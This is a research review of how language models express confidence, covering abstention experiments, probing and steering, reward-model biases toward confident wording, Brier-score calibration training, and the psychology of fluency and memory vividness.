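The gap doesn't depend on the warning in the third prompt. Without the warning, GPT-4o abstained on 35% of the SimpleQA questions instead of 72%, but the median gap for phrases across the eight pairings was +0.16, slightly larger than with the warning.

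### Could a simple cutoff explain the gap?

A positive gap can appear even if stated confidence is purely an estimate of truth. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 100 answers at 60% confidence, of which 60 are right, and 100 at 90%, of which 90 are right. If it withholds every answer below 75%, its confidence predicts abstaining with an AUROC of 1. But some of the answers at 60% are right and some of those at 90% are wrong, so the AUROC for correctness is only 0.70, and the gap is +0.30.

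To rule this out, Kumaran had to remove the part of stated confidence that reflected whether an answer was correct, then check whether the rest still predicted abstaining. Kumaran used token probability as a stand-in for evidence about truth because it was the best available predictor of correctness. For each model and benchmark, Kumaran fitted a straight line that predicted stated confidence from token probability, then subtracted the line's prediction from the actual rating. If the line predicts 80% for an answer and the model states 95%, the remainder is +15 points. Kumaran argues that if stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of truth, the remainder should be noise that predicts neither correctness nor abstaining.

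After Kumaran removed what the confidence phrases shared with token probability, the remainder still predicted abstaining in all eight pairings (median AUROC 0.64), but it predicted correctness no better than guessing (median 0.49). In several pairings, the AUROC for correctness was clearly below 0.5, so answers with unusually low stated confidence for their token probability were right slightly more often. When Kumaran instead removed from token probability what it shared with the phrases, it still predicted both correctness (0.69) and abstaining (0.63).

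The remaining predictive ability varied a lot between models. On SimpleQA, Gemma 4's phrases kept about 90% of their above-chance ability to predict whether the model would abstain, but GPT-4o's kept only 17%. GPT-4o's numerical ratings kept about half.

Kumaran concludes that stated confidence partly reflects a readiness to commit to an answer. The analysis does show that part of the rating predicts the model's decision but not whether the answer is right, at least as far as token probability captures the evidence. It is less clear that this part is a separate readiness to commit, because the model might misjudge whether the answer is right, and the same error might affect both the rating and the decision. The subtraction would not remove this shared error either. Shared errors are likely because the rating and decision prompts present the same question and answer in nearly the same words.

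One possible source is a bias toward answers the model has already given. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) found that models become more confident in an answer after choosing it, and tend to keep it despite evidence against it. Both of Kumaran's later prompts label the answer as the model's own. An equal boost to every answer wouldn't affect the AUROC, but a larger boost to some answers could raise their ratings and make the model more likely to stand by them. Kumaran doesn't establish which cues the ratings depend on, but suggests that the ease of producing the answer may be one.

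### Reasoning models

The gap also appeared in four models that reason in writing before they answer: Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen 3 235B in reasoning mode, Kimi K2 and GPT-OSS-120B. Kumaran tested them on four benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard expert questions. The models saw their earlier reasoning both when they rated an answer and when they decided whether to give it. The gap for phrases was positive in 15 of the 16 model-benchmark pairs, with a median of +0.16. In GPT-OSS-120B on MMLU-Pro, stated confidence predicted correctness fairly well (0.77) but predicted abstaining almost perfectly (0.96).

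Ruling out a simple cutoff is harder for these models because, by the end of a long chain of reasoning, a model has often settled on an answer and assigns it nearly all the probability, whether or not it is right. On most questions, Kumaran therefore interrupted the reasoning 95% of the way through and read the probabilities there. Even so, token probability predicted correctness worse than stated confidence did in four of the seven pairings where it was available. After Kumaran removed the effects of both token probability and correctness, stated confidence kept a median of 87% of its ability to predict abstaining. That figure is high, but token probability measures the evidence poorly, so removing its effect still leaves some of the effect of the evidence.

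### Is the decision already there?

Kumaran trained two probes on Gemma 4's activity just after it answered, before the prompt that offered the choice to abstain. One probe predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, while the other predicted correctness with only 0.66. At the end of the question, before the model had seen the options, the same kinds of probe reached 0.68 and 0.53. Along the direction that predicted the decision, the answers formed two distinct clusters. The smaller one contained 15.7% of the answers, close to the 15.3% that the model later withheld. Whether the model would keep an answer therefore seems to have been largely determined before it was offered the choice to abstain.

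Kumaran then tested whether activity linked to stated confidence affects the decision. As in the newline experiments, the steering direction was the difference in average activity between answers with high and low ratings. It overlapped with a similar direction for token probability, so Kumaran removed the overlap, leaving a direction specific to stated confidence.

Steering Gemma 4 toward low confidence along this direction made it abstain more often. Steering it toward high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because it abstained on only about 15% of questions without steering. Steering along the direction specific to token probability also changed whether it abstained, so abstaining depends on more than the signal behind stated confidence. In Gemma 3, the two original directions were too similar for Kumaran to separate their effects.

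An earlier steering experiment, in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, had a much larger effect. Gemma 3 could choose one of four answers or abstain. It abstained on 66.5% of questions when steered toward low confidence and on 7.0% when steered toward high confidence. But the researchers had built the steering direction from the difference between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in abstaining, so adding that direction should favor answering almost by construction. Kumaran's later experiment took its direction from prompts that offered no chance to abstain, so it is better evidence that confidence itself affects the decision.

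The earlier experiment still shows that Gemma 3's willingness to answer had little to do with whether its answers were right. When steering raised the share of questions it answered from 33.5% to 93%, its accuracy on those it answered fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%, which implies that the additional answers were right about half the time.

### Why didn't higher penalties change the decisions?

If confidence drives abstention, a model should abstain more when mistakes are costly. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested this by telling ten models that a right answer scored 1 point, abstaining scored 0, and a wrong answer lost λ points. If c is the chance that an answer is right, the expected score for giving it is

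c − (1 − c)λ

This is above zero only when c is greater than λ / (1 + λ). With a penalty of 1, the model should answer if it is more than 50% confident. With a penalty of 10 the threshold is 91%, and with a penalty of 100 it is 99%. The prompt stated the penalty but not the threshold.

As the penalty for a wrong answer rose from 0.1 to 100, the models kept answering almost every question, and their stated confidence hardly changed. Confidence should stay stable, since a larger penalty doesn't make an answer any less likely to be true, but the models should have abstained more often. On the HLE questions, GPT-5-mini stated an average confidence of 67% when penalties were 10 or higher. At that confidence and a penalty of 10, answering has an expected score of 0.67 − 3.3, or about −2.6, while abstaining scores 0. Telling the model to use its confidence to decide, and to abstain if it wasn't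 confident enough, made almost no difference.

Wang and colleagues then applied the thresholds themselves, withholding every answer whose stated confidence was too low. On HLE with penalties of 10 or more, this raised GPT-5-nano's average score, scaled for the size of the penalty, from −0.688 to −0.004. They take such gains as evidence that the models' stated confidence contained useful information that the models didn't use when deciding whether to answer. But abstaining on every question would have scored 0, better than any of the ten models did even with the thresholds applied. The improvement on these questions may have come simply from answering fewer of them.

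The results on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, are more convincing. Averaged over all penalties, GPT-5-nano's score rose from 0.156 to 0.264, which is better than always abstaining. But a rule that answered every question at low penalties and none at high ones might have achieved part of this gain without using differences in confidence between questions.

#### Do the experiments conflict?

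Kumaran's finding that stated confidence predicts abstaining is compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding that penalties don't. Kumaran kept the prompt the same and looked at which answers a model withheld, while Wang and colleagues changed the stakes and looked at how many it withheld. If a model always withheld the 5% of answers it was least confident in, its confidence would perfectly predict which answers it withheld, even though the penalty for mistakes had no effect.

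This is in tension with another part of *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. The researchers told models to answer only if their confidence exceeded a threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%. The models abstained more often as the threshold rose, but they didn't follow it exactly. GPT-4o was far too cautious. When its confidence, measured by token probability, was 80%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of about 46%, even though 80% is well above that.

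The most likely explanation is that the two groups asked the models to do different things. A prompt that states a threshold of 91% gives the model a number to compare with its confidence, whereas a prompt that states a penalty of 10 leaves the model to work out the threshold. Wang and colleagues also had the model answer, rate its confidence and decide whether to abstain in a single reply, and their prompt asked for its "best answer." Small changes like these can have a large effect. Gemma 3 almost never abstained when given the prompt that worked for GPT-4o, and it abstained more often only after the researchers tried 20 rewordings and picked the one that worked best.

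*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) describes further evidence for this explanation. In another experiment, frontier models abstained more as penalties grew, though not as much as they should have. They made better choices when deciding whether to answer was a separate task, or when the researchers split the decision into answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected score. Other studies found that an instruction to abstain, or an added "Unknown" option, could change abstention more than the size of the penalty did.

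Wang and colleagues are therefore probably wrong to conclude that current models cannot turn uncertainty into decisions that account for risk. Their result is still relevant to anyone who describes the stakes in an ordinary prompt and expects the model to become more careful.

### Does "probably" keep the same meaning?

Models often choose their own phrases to express confidence, and "probably" may not indicate the same confidence in an answer about history as in one about medicine. Liu and Cohan (2026) examined this in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, using 13 models and 11 sets of questions. They told each model to answer briefly and, when uncertain, to use at most one such phrase per sentence. For every sentence, they sampled more answers to the same question and measured the share that didn't contradict the sentence. They treated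 the average share for each phrase as its meaning for that model on that set of questions.

This approach doesn't require models to use words as people do. If a model said "perhaps" whenever its sampled answers nearly all agreed, readers could in principle learn to treat the word as a sign of high confidence, as long as its meaning stayed the same.

A phrase's average agreement predicted agreement for new sentences fairly well within a set of questions, but less well across sets. Liu and Cohan found a typical error of 8 to 16 percentage points, depending on the model, for new sentences from the same set, and 12 to 29 for sentences from a different set. GPT-5's error rose from 11 points to 26. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest errors, 8 and 12 points, but this was partly because its phrases differed so little from one another, which also makes them less useful.

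The models ranked their phrases in a fairly consistent order across topics, but most of that consistency came from the difference between using a phrase of uncertainty and using none. When Liu and Cohan left out the sentences with no such phrase, the average rank correlation between sets of questions fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. It did not fall for one small Qwen model. So for most of the models they analyzed this way, readers can learn more from whether the model hedges than from whether it chooses "probably" or "possibly."

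What a phrase meant also shifted with the difficulty of the questions. In eight of the 13 models, the agreement associated with a phrase correlated at 0.6 or more with the model's accuracy on the question set. "Probably" therefore tends to indicate less agreement on a hard topic than on an easy one, even though readers need the warning more on hard topics.

### Standing by an answer and having the fact

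Neither Kumaran nor Wang and colleagues measured what the models had stored, so their results bear on grounding only indirectly. A model's readiness to stand by an answer would be evidence that it has stored the fact if it stood by stored facts more often than by guesses. The closest available comparison is between right and wrong answers. Kumaran's abstention rates on SimpleQA imply the following:

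| Model | Share of answers it stood by | Right among all answers | Right among answers it stood by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 32% | 54% | 64% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 85% | 58% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 28% | 64% | 80% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 91% | 65% | 66% |

GPT-4o was considerably more likely to be right when it stood by an answer than when it withheld one. Gemma 4 showed hardly any difference, so someone who could predict its decisions from its stated confidence would learn almost nothing about which answers to trust. The same is true of Qwen's reasoning mode on the HLE questions. It got 9% of them right, and it withheld 7% of its right answers and 27% of its wrong ones. The answers it stood by were therefore right about 11% of the time. Accuracy on SimpleQA also overstates how often the models had stored the answers, because a random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time.

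A decision-truth gap doesn't by itself show that confidence is ungrounded. A model's confidence in a memorized falsehood can be grounded, but the gap widens if the model stands by that false answer. Memorized falsehoods are a weaker explanation for the part of stated confidence that remains after accounting for token probability, because a firmly stored falsehood should usually raise token probability too.

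Stated confidence may also add little once a model has answered. If the model abstains whenever it isn't ready to commit, answering already shows that it is ready, so a rating adds information only if it distinguishes between the answers the model gives. The confidence phrases did this poorly in Kumaran's four models without written reasoning. Whether an answer was right explained at most about 5% of the variation in ratings that remained after accounting for the decision to answer or abstain.

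A direct test would sort questions by whether the model has stored the answer, as Calderon and colleagues did with facts from Wikipedia, and then let the model abstain. If it stood by lucky guesses as often as recalled facts, its readiness to answer would not indicate what it had stored. If it stood by both recalled facts and memorized falsehoods more often than guesses, its readiness would track stored information, but the user would still need another way to check whether that information was true.

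## Does training teach when to be confident or how confidence sounds?

People often write about how sure they are, so a model could learn from its training text to put "95%" after an answer without learning which answers are that likely to be correct. Researchers have studied this by tracing stated confidence back to specific training texts and by changing what post-training rewards.

### Tracing a rating back to training texts

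Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, introduced a tracing method called TracVC. It requires access to a model's training data, so they worked mainly with the OLMo models, whose developers publish theirs. The method has four steps:

1. The model answers a question, and a second prompt asks for the probability that the answer is correct.
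2. A search engine finds the ten training texts whose words best match the question and answer (content texts), and the ten that best match the request for a probability and the number the model gave (confidence texts).
3. The researchers estimate how much each text influenced the rating.
4. They compare every content text with every confidence text, which makes 100 pairings per question. Over all questions, they divide the number of pairings the content texts win by the number they lose.

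The influence estimates use gradients. A gradient describes how to adjust a network's internal numbers so that it predicts a given text better. Xia and colleagues compute one gradient for a training text, g₁, and another for the whole exchange with the model, g₂, covering the question, the answer, the request and the rating. If the two point in similar directions, learning to predict the training text would also have made the exchange more likely. The estimate is the cosine similarity between them:

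influence = (g₁ · g₂) / (|g₁| × |g₂|)

Suppose that the content texts for one question win 44 of the 100 pairings and lose 56. The ratio is 44 / 56 = 0.79, and a ratio below 1 means that the confidence texts had more influence. The researchers call this property "content groundness." They searched the pretraining and post-training data separately, then pooled the results:

| Model | Pretraining texts | Post-training texts | Pooled | Pooled, without the stated number |
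|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-13B | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| OLMo2-7B | 1.12 | 1.72 | 1.42 | 1.41 |
| OLMo-7B | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.16 | 1.17 |

A ratio of 0.78 means that content texts won about 44% of the pairings, and 1.42 means about 59%. The larger model therefore relied less on content. Xia and colleagues suggest this is because larger models are more sensitive to superficial patterns, but one 13-billion-parameter model is weak evidence for that. Later stages of post-training raised the ratio in OLMo-7B and a Llama model but lowered it in both OLMo2 models.

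The ratio was also higher on questions that OLMo2-13B answered correctly. We would expect this if the model drew on relevant training texts when it had stored the answer. However, the link was statistically significant only in that model.

#### How much can the method show?

The last column of the table is a problem for TracVC. Xia and colleagues recalculated the ratio after deleting the stated confidence from the exchange, and took the small changes as a sign that the method is robust. But a ratio that hardly changes without the stated confidence can't explain why a model said 95% rather than 50%. It seems mostly to measure how training texts relate to the question, the answer and the request for a confidence level.

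Shared words may also affect the score more than they should. The researchers calculate gradients only for the input embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token as it enters the network. A text affects only the embeddings of tokens it contains, so only tokens that appear in both the training text and the exchange can add to the estimate. The search that picked the texts also matched words, so it could miss an article that describes Oasis's first gig in different words from the question, and return one that mentions both Oasis and the Boardwalk without saying who played there first.

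The result also depends on how influence is summarized. For OLMo2-13B, the most influential text was a confidence text from pretraining in more than half of cases, but content texts had more influence on average. Each list contains only ten texts from an enormous collection, and no one retrained a model without them to check the estimates. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that such estimates sometimes poorly predict the effects of retraining.

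Even an accurate ratio below 1 wouldn't show that a model's confidence is ungrounded. A model has to learn how to answer a request for a probability, and texts about probability are an obvious source. It could learn the format from those texts and still base the number on its stored information. TracVC's results are weak evidence that some models imitate confident language.

### Rewards that favor confidence

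Experiments on post-training provide clearer evidence, because researchers can change the reward and observe the effect. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose the response they prefer from each pair, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The language model then learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, found that reward models of the time rated responses higher for expressing high confidence, regardless of their quality. They added a random confidence score of 7 to 10 (out of 10) to one copy of a response and 0 to 3 to another. The reward models consistently rated the more confident copy higher, even when people had rejected the response. The bias was probably accidental, since the data used to train reward models rarely included confidence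 scores. On a set of commonsense questions, two models that had undergone preference training gave mostly high confidence scores, while their versions from before that training had used a wider range.

Leng and colleagues tried two remedies. One trains the reward model to prefer high confidence on responses people chose and low confidence on those they rejected. With Llama 3 8B, this cut the ECE on school math problems by 6.44 percentage points compared with ordinary RLHF. The other removes the confidence score before the reward model judges the response, then adjusts the reward:

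adjusted reward = r + 2 × (r − average) × (s − 0.5)

Here r is the reward for the response alone, and s is the stated confidence. If the model stated 90%, a response that scores one point above the recent average gains 0.8 points, and a response one point below it loses 0.8. Both remedies teach the model to be confident in responses that a reward model scores highly. The reward model has no access to what the language model has stored, so it can't distinguish a recalled fact from a well-written guess.

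#### Why guessing pays

Training can encourage guessing even if it doesn't reward confident wording. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out that most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know." A guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore scores 0.05 points on average, while abstaining scores zero. Of the ten popular benchmarks they surveyed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know," and the tenth gave partial credit at most. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew it, the model gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

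"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that tests include a confidence target, t, in the prompt and deduct t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points. The experiments on penalties and abstention use the same formula, but without the target in the prompt.

The argument convincingly explains why models answer when they should abstain, but it doesn't directly explain inflated confidence ratings, because a grader who ignores the rating gives the model no reason to raise it. Right-or-wrong rewards seem to raise it anyway. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B to reason about questions, rewarding only correct answers, and asked for its confidence afterward. It stated 85 to 100% on practically everything. On six sets of questions unlike those in training, its average ECE rose from 0.40 before training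 to 0.46 after, and its AUROC fell from 0.54 to 0.50.

### Making honesty the best policy

Damani and colleagues then changed the reward to include the stated confidence. Write c for the result (1 if the answer is right, 0 if wrong) and q for the confidence, from 0 to 1. The new reward is

R = c − (q − c)²

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of error in forecasts. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the average squared error is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), just as it was for success rates. The average reward is therefore

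p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)²

The model controls q, so it maximizes its expected reward by stating q = p, which makes the last term zero. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% gives an average reward of 0.36, while stating 95% gives about 0.24. When q = p, the expected reward is p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

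The error has to be squared. If the penalty were the plain difference between q and c, the average penalty at p = 0.6 would be 0.6(1 − q) + 0.4q = 0.6 − 0.2q. This is smallest at q = 1, so the model would learn to claim 100% confidence in any answer that was more likely right than wrong. The reward also has to include the point for a right answer. When Damani and colleagues rewarded calibration alone, the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, which was perfectly calibrated because the answers were always wrong.

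#### Results on familiar and unfamiliar questions

The training questions came from HotpotQA, which supplies paragraphs containing the facts needed for each answer. The researchers removed one of the two necessary paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third. In this table, the first figure in each pair is for the model trained only on correctness, and the second is for the model trained with the Brier reward:

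| Questions | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 63.0%, 62.1% | 0.37, 0.03 | 0.50, 0.69 |
| Average of six unfamiliar sets | 53.9%, 56.2% | 0.46, 0.21 | 0.50, 0.68 |
| TriviaQA (unfamiliar) | 62.2%, 60.8% | 0.38, 0.06 | 0.50, 0.73 |
| SimpleQA (unfamiliar) | 12.4%, 12.1% | 0.88, 0.34 | 0.50, 0.60 |
| CommonsenseQA (unfamiliar) | 90.8%, 91.3% | 0.09, 0.30 | 0.50, 0.73 |

The results for TriviaQA and SimpleQA are the most relevant to stored information, because the model answered those questions without supporting text. The training had mainly taught it to notice when something was missing from the prompt, but its confidence also became more informative when it relied on its weights. On SimpleQA the improvement was small, and the model remained badly overconfident. On CommonsenseQA its calibration was worse than the other model's, because the other model usually claimed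 near certainty and got nearly all of those questions right.

The Brier-trained model also wrote a short analysis of its doubts before stating its confidence. In one SimpleQA example, it invented a winner for an oceanography award and stated 25% confidence, giving as one reason that the name was "not a well-known figure" in the field. The model trained only on correctness invented a different winner and stated 100%. The lower number is much more useful. But if the written reason was the real one, the model was judging how familiar the name was, which wouldn't lower its confidence in popular wrong answers.

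#### Why models keep using the same few numbers

The Brier reward doesn't always help a model separate right answers from wrong ones. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, used it to train Qwen3-8B on math problems. The ECE fell, but the AUROC didn't rise. The model had learned to shift between a few frequently used confidence values so that its average confidence was about right. From an easier set of problems to a harder one, its success rate fell by 39.1%, but its average confidence fell by only 9.7%.

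They trace this to how reinforcement learning works. The model tries out responses and learns from the rewards, so it learns little about numbers it rarely states. For each number, the push that training gives is

push = π × (u − average reward)

where π is the probability that the model states the number, and u is the average reward for stating it. If a model says "30%" once in a thousand responses, the push toward it is tiny even when 30% would be the best thing to say. Before training, the three models they examined stated less than 50% in fewer than one in twenty responses.

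*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) also reports that calibration-trained models use a few confidence values for right and wrong answers alike. Damani's main model used the full range, but it started from a version of Qwen without post-training. When the researchers started from Qwen3-8B or from a post-trained OLMo 2 model, the AUROC on HotpotQA reached only 0.58.

Wang and colleagues widen the range of confidence the model expresses before reinforcement learning begins. They have the model attempt each question 50 times, then set a target confidence for each response halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the response's own score, which is 100% if right and 0% if wrong. If the model succeeds 40% of the time, its right answers get a target of 70% and its wrong ones 20%. They then train the model on equal numbers of responses at each target. Adding this stage improved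 both calibration and AUROC with all five reinforcement learning methods they tested.

### Teaching Gemma to report its success rate

A similar lack of low numbers ruined an experiment on Gemma 3 4B. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) wanted the model to state in one attempt what researchers normally learn by sampling many answers. Cacioli preregistered the study, recording the method and success criteria before collecting the results. At the start, the model gave near-maximum confidence to 97.7% of its answers, and its AUROC was 0.554.

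Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions and turned the number of correct ones into a confidence target, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Cacioli then trained the model on its most common answer to each question, followed by the target. The plan was to use only questions where that answer was correct, so that the model wouldn't learn falsehoods. This left 1,107 questions, nearly all with high targets. The model learned to say 95% regardless of the question. Its AUROC fell to 0.509, and the experiment failed under the preregistered rules.

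Cacioli then tried again with all 2,000 questions, which wasn't in the plan. The AUROC on new questions rose to 0.774. A control model trained on the same answers with shuffled targets reached only 0.501, so the improvement came from matching each question with the right target.

The successful model almost always gave its confidence as either 95% or 5%. Its answers were right 77.1% of the time at 95% and 22.3% of the time at 5%, so its confidence ratings separated right answers from wrong ones well but were still poorly calibrated. Its accuracy on trivia dropped from 57.2% to 49.7%. Learning from wrong answers is probably not the main reason for the drop, since accuracy had fallen just as far in the first attempt. The result comes from an unplanned analysis of a single small model, so it needs replication.

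The targets are based on how often the model answers correctly, though Cacioli describes them as the model's "self-consistency." If the model gives the same wrong answer ten times, its sampling agreement is 100%, but its target is 5%. Setting the targets requires knowing the right answers, so the model could not have worked them out just by comparing its own answers. The experiment therefore taught the model to predict its success rate.

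### Does better calibration mean better grounding?

Training against an answer key can improve calibration while making confidence less grounded. Suppose a model has memorized a falsehood and states 90% confidence because of it. After training, it might state 20% because it has learned that it often gets this type of question wrong. The lower number better predicts whether the answer is right, but it depends less on what the model has stored about the question. This training also rewards high confidence in lucky guesses.

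Some evidence suggests that calibration training helps a model make better use of information it already has. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that training sharpened an existing confidence signal in a model's late layers, and that most of the model's remaining errors came with confidence of 50% or less. This fits with the finding that models' ratings are less informative than they could be, because networks contain confidence signals that the ratings don't fully use and sometimes circuits that inflate confidence. Connecting the existing signal to the stated number would tie that number more closely to what the model has stored if the signal depends on stored facts, but if it mostly reflects how hard a question looks, the same training would only make the model better at judging difficulty.

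*LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* looks at what such training actually teaches. The researchers trained ten models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability they would give to the correct option. They compared these predictions with the models' accuracy and with their consistency, which measures how far a model concentrates its probability on one option, right or wrong:

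consistency = 1 − H / log M

H is the entropy of the model's probabilities, which measures how spread out they are, and M is the number of options. If a model gives 97% to one wrong option out of four and 1% to each of the others, its accuracy on that question is 0.01, but its consistency is 0.88.

One Qwen model's predictions followed accuracy almost perfectly on arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions (r = 0.99, compared with 0.84 for consistency). On medical questions about topics outside its training, its predictions followed consistency more closely (0.94, compared with 0.81 for accuracy). The model predicted success on many questions it reliably got wrong. The other models generally showed the same pattern, and they learned to track consistency earlier in training than accuracy.

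Calibration training therefore teaches a model more than how confidence sounds. On unfamiliar questions, though, it may mainly teach the model to report how strongly it favors an answer. That only partly reflects stored information, because a habit of guessing can make the model favor an answer as strongly as a stored fact would.

A better test would be to teach a calibration-trained model some new facts, then check whether its stated confidence rises on questions about those facts but not on similar questions whose answers it still doesn't know. The two sets of questions should be equally difficult and involve equally familiar names. Researchers would also need to include questions that the model had already been getting right by guessing. If the model's stated confidence tracks its stored information, it should rise on those questions once the model learns the facts, even though its answers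 stay the same.

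## Do fluency and vivid detail show that a fact is stored?

Most answers from a language model come without a confidence rating, so readers judge them by how they are written. A fluent answer full of names and dates sounds like it came from someone who knows the subject. Psychologists have studied how people use fluency and detail to judge both what they hear and what they remember.

### When fluency is a fair cue

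Psychologists define fluency as the felt ease of processing something. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, varied this ease by changing the color of text, which has no bearing on whether a statement is true. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", on a white screen and asked whether each was true. Some statements were in blue or red, which are easy to read on white, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder. The students judged the harder-to-read statements true at about the rate expected from chance, and the easier ones true significantly more often. The effect was small, about 0.13 standard deviations.

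Wording can also make a statement seem truer. People rate "Birds of a feather flock together" as truer than "Birds of a feather flock conjointly," although the two mean the same thing. Reber and Unkelbach (2010) describe this and similar experiments in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*. They note that people seem unable to tell whether a statement is easy to process because they have met it before, because it rhymes or because it is clearly printed.

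They nonetheless defend fluency as a guide to truth, using Bayes' theorem:

P(true | fluent) = P(fluent | true) × P(true) / [P(fluent | true) × P(true) + P(fluent | false) × P(false)]

Reber and Unkelbach apply this only to statements a person has met before, and assume that meeting a statement makes it equally fluent whether it is true or false. The fluency terms then cancel, leaving P(true), the share of statements the person has met that are true. If that share is 90%, a statement that is fluent because the person has met it before has a 90% chance of being true. They expect the real share to be high because people mostly say what they believe. The Great Pyramid also has only one true height but endless possible false ones, so the true height should come up more often than any other, unless a particular falsehood has become established.

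Reber and Unkelbach take their standard for justification from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who holds that a belief is justified if the process behind it yields a high enough share of true beliefs. They count any share above chance as high enough. In one experiment, people judged about 60% of previously seen statements true. If 90% of such statements are true, these judgments are right with probability 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58, which is above chance.

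A success rate of 58% seems a low standard for justified belief. A bigger limitation is that, once the fluency terms cancel, fluency can't help someone tell which of the statements they have heard are true. It only indicates that they have probably heard a statement before, and how likely that statement is to be true depends on how reliable their sources are.

The result also changes if we count statements people haven't encountered. In a reviewer's example, which the paper reproduces, one in 1,000 of all possible statements is true. A third of the true statements are fluent, compared with one in 1,000 of the false ones. A fluent statement then has about a 25% chance of being true, which is 250 times the chance for a statement picked at random, but it is still probably false.

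People can also learn to treat fluency as a sign of falsehood. Unkelbach (2007), in *Reversing the Truth Effect*, proposed that people rely on fluency because experience has taught them that it goes with truth. In the experiments, participants first saw statements they could easily classify as true or false, such as "A day has 24 hours." For one group, all the easy-to-read statements were true and the hard-to-read ones false, while a second group saw the reverse. When the second group then saw statements they couldn't classify, they judged the hard-to-read ones true more often.

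*Truth feels easy* tested whether people could learn the link between ease and truth from experience. In five experiments with 712 participants, people found true statements easier to read than false ones, but only if they already knew which were which, so ease went with what they believed. This suggests that fluency is a better sign of stored information than of truth, since a falsehood that someone firmly believes should feel easy too. But fluency also depends on the color of the text, which is unrelated to what the reader has stored.

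### The feeling of knowing

Someone who can't recall a name may still feel sure they would recognize it. In *How Do We Know That We Know?* (1993), the psychologist Asher Koriat argued that this feeling depends on how much comes to mind when people search their memory, and how easily. Koriat rejected the idea that people detect the stored memory directly, and argued that they have no separate way to check whether what comes to mind is right. When people tried to remember short strings of letters, their feeling of knowing rose with the number of letters they could produce, including wrong ones.

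The feeling still predicted whether people would later recognize the right string, because most of the letters that came to mind were correct. It is less useful when a question reliably brings a wrong answer to mind. When asked for the capital of Australia, many people will think of Sydney, along with its harbor and opera house, and these details can make them feel that they know the answer.

A cue that helps answer one question about a subject can be useless for another. Reber and Unkelbach discuss an experiment in which German students did better than American students at saying whether San Diego or San Antonio has more people. Many of the Germans had heard only of San Diego and chose it. Large cities appear in newspapers more often, so recognizing a name is a fair guide to population, but it wouldn't help someone decide which city was founded first. The "known entity" features in language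 models have the same limitation.

### Vivid memories of September 11

People often describe their memories of hearing shocking news as if they were looking at a photograph. Psychologists call these flashbulb memories, and early researchers took their vividness as a sign of unusual accuracy. *Confidence, Not Consistency, Characterizes Flashbulb Memories* (Talarico and Rubin, 2003) tested this by comparing flashbulb memories with ordinary memories of the same age.

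On September 12, 2001, 54 students at Duke University described how they had heard about the attacks the day before. They also described an everyday event from the preceding days, such as a party or a sports game. For each memory, they answered the same questions about where they were, who was with them and what they were doing, then rated it on seven-point scales for properties such as vividness and how strongly they believed it was accurate. Talarico and Rubin split the students into three groups of 18 and tested each group only once more, after 7, 42 or 224 days, so that repeated questioning would not strengthen the memories.

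Two raters compared each student's accounts. If a student first mentioned "a friend" and later "Sue," the detail counted as consistent. If "Mike" became "Sue," it was inconsistent. Talarico and Rubin couldn't check what had really happened, but when two accounts conflict, at least one must be wrong. The averages changed as follows compared with the students tested after a week:

| Change from the one-week group | September 11 memory | Everyday memory |
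|---|---|---|
| Consistent details after 6 weeks | 1.78 fewer | 1.93 fewer |
| Consistent details after 32 weeks | 2.67 fewer | 3.15 fewer |
| Inconsistent details after 6 weeks | 0.44 more | No change |
| Inconsistent details after 32 weeks | 1.38 more | 1.67 more |

Memories of September 11 and of everyday events deteriorated at about the same rate, but ratings of vividness and belief in the memory's accuracy fell for everyday events and stayed high for September 11. The F statistic tests whether the two kinds of memory changed differently between sessions, and it should be around 1 if they didn't. It was 0.45 for consistent details, 8.29 for belief and 10.67 for vividness.

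For everyday events, vividness was a rough guide to the state of the memory, since both declined together. This was not true for September 11. Students talked and thought about the attacks far more than about the everyday event, and those who had rehearsed the memory more at the start tended to believe in it more later (r = 0.29). None of the initial ratings, including those for emotion, predicted how many details would stay consistent. However, memories that came as a coherent story in the first account later had fewer inconsistencies (r = −0.32).

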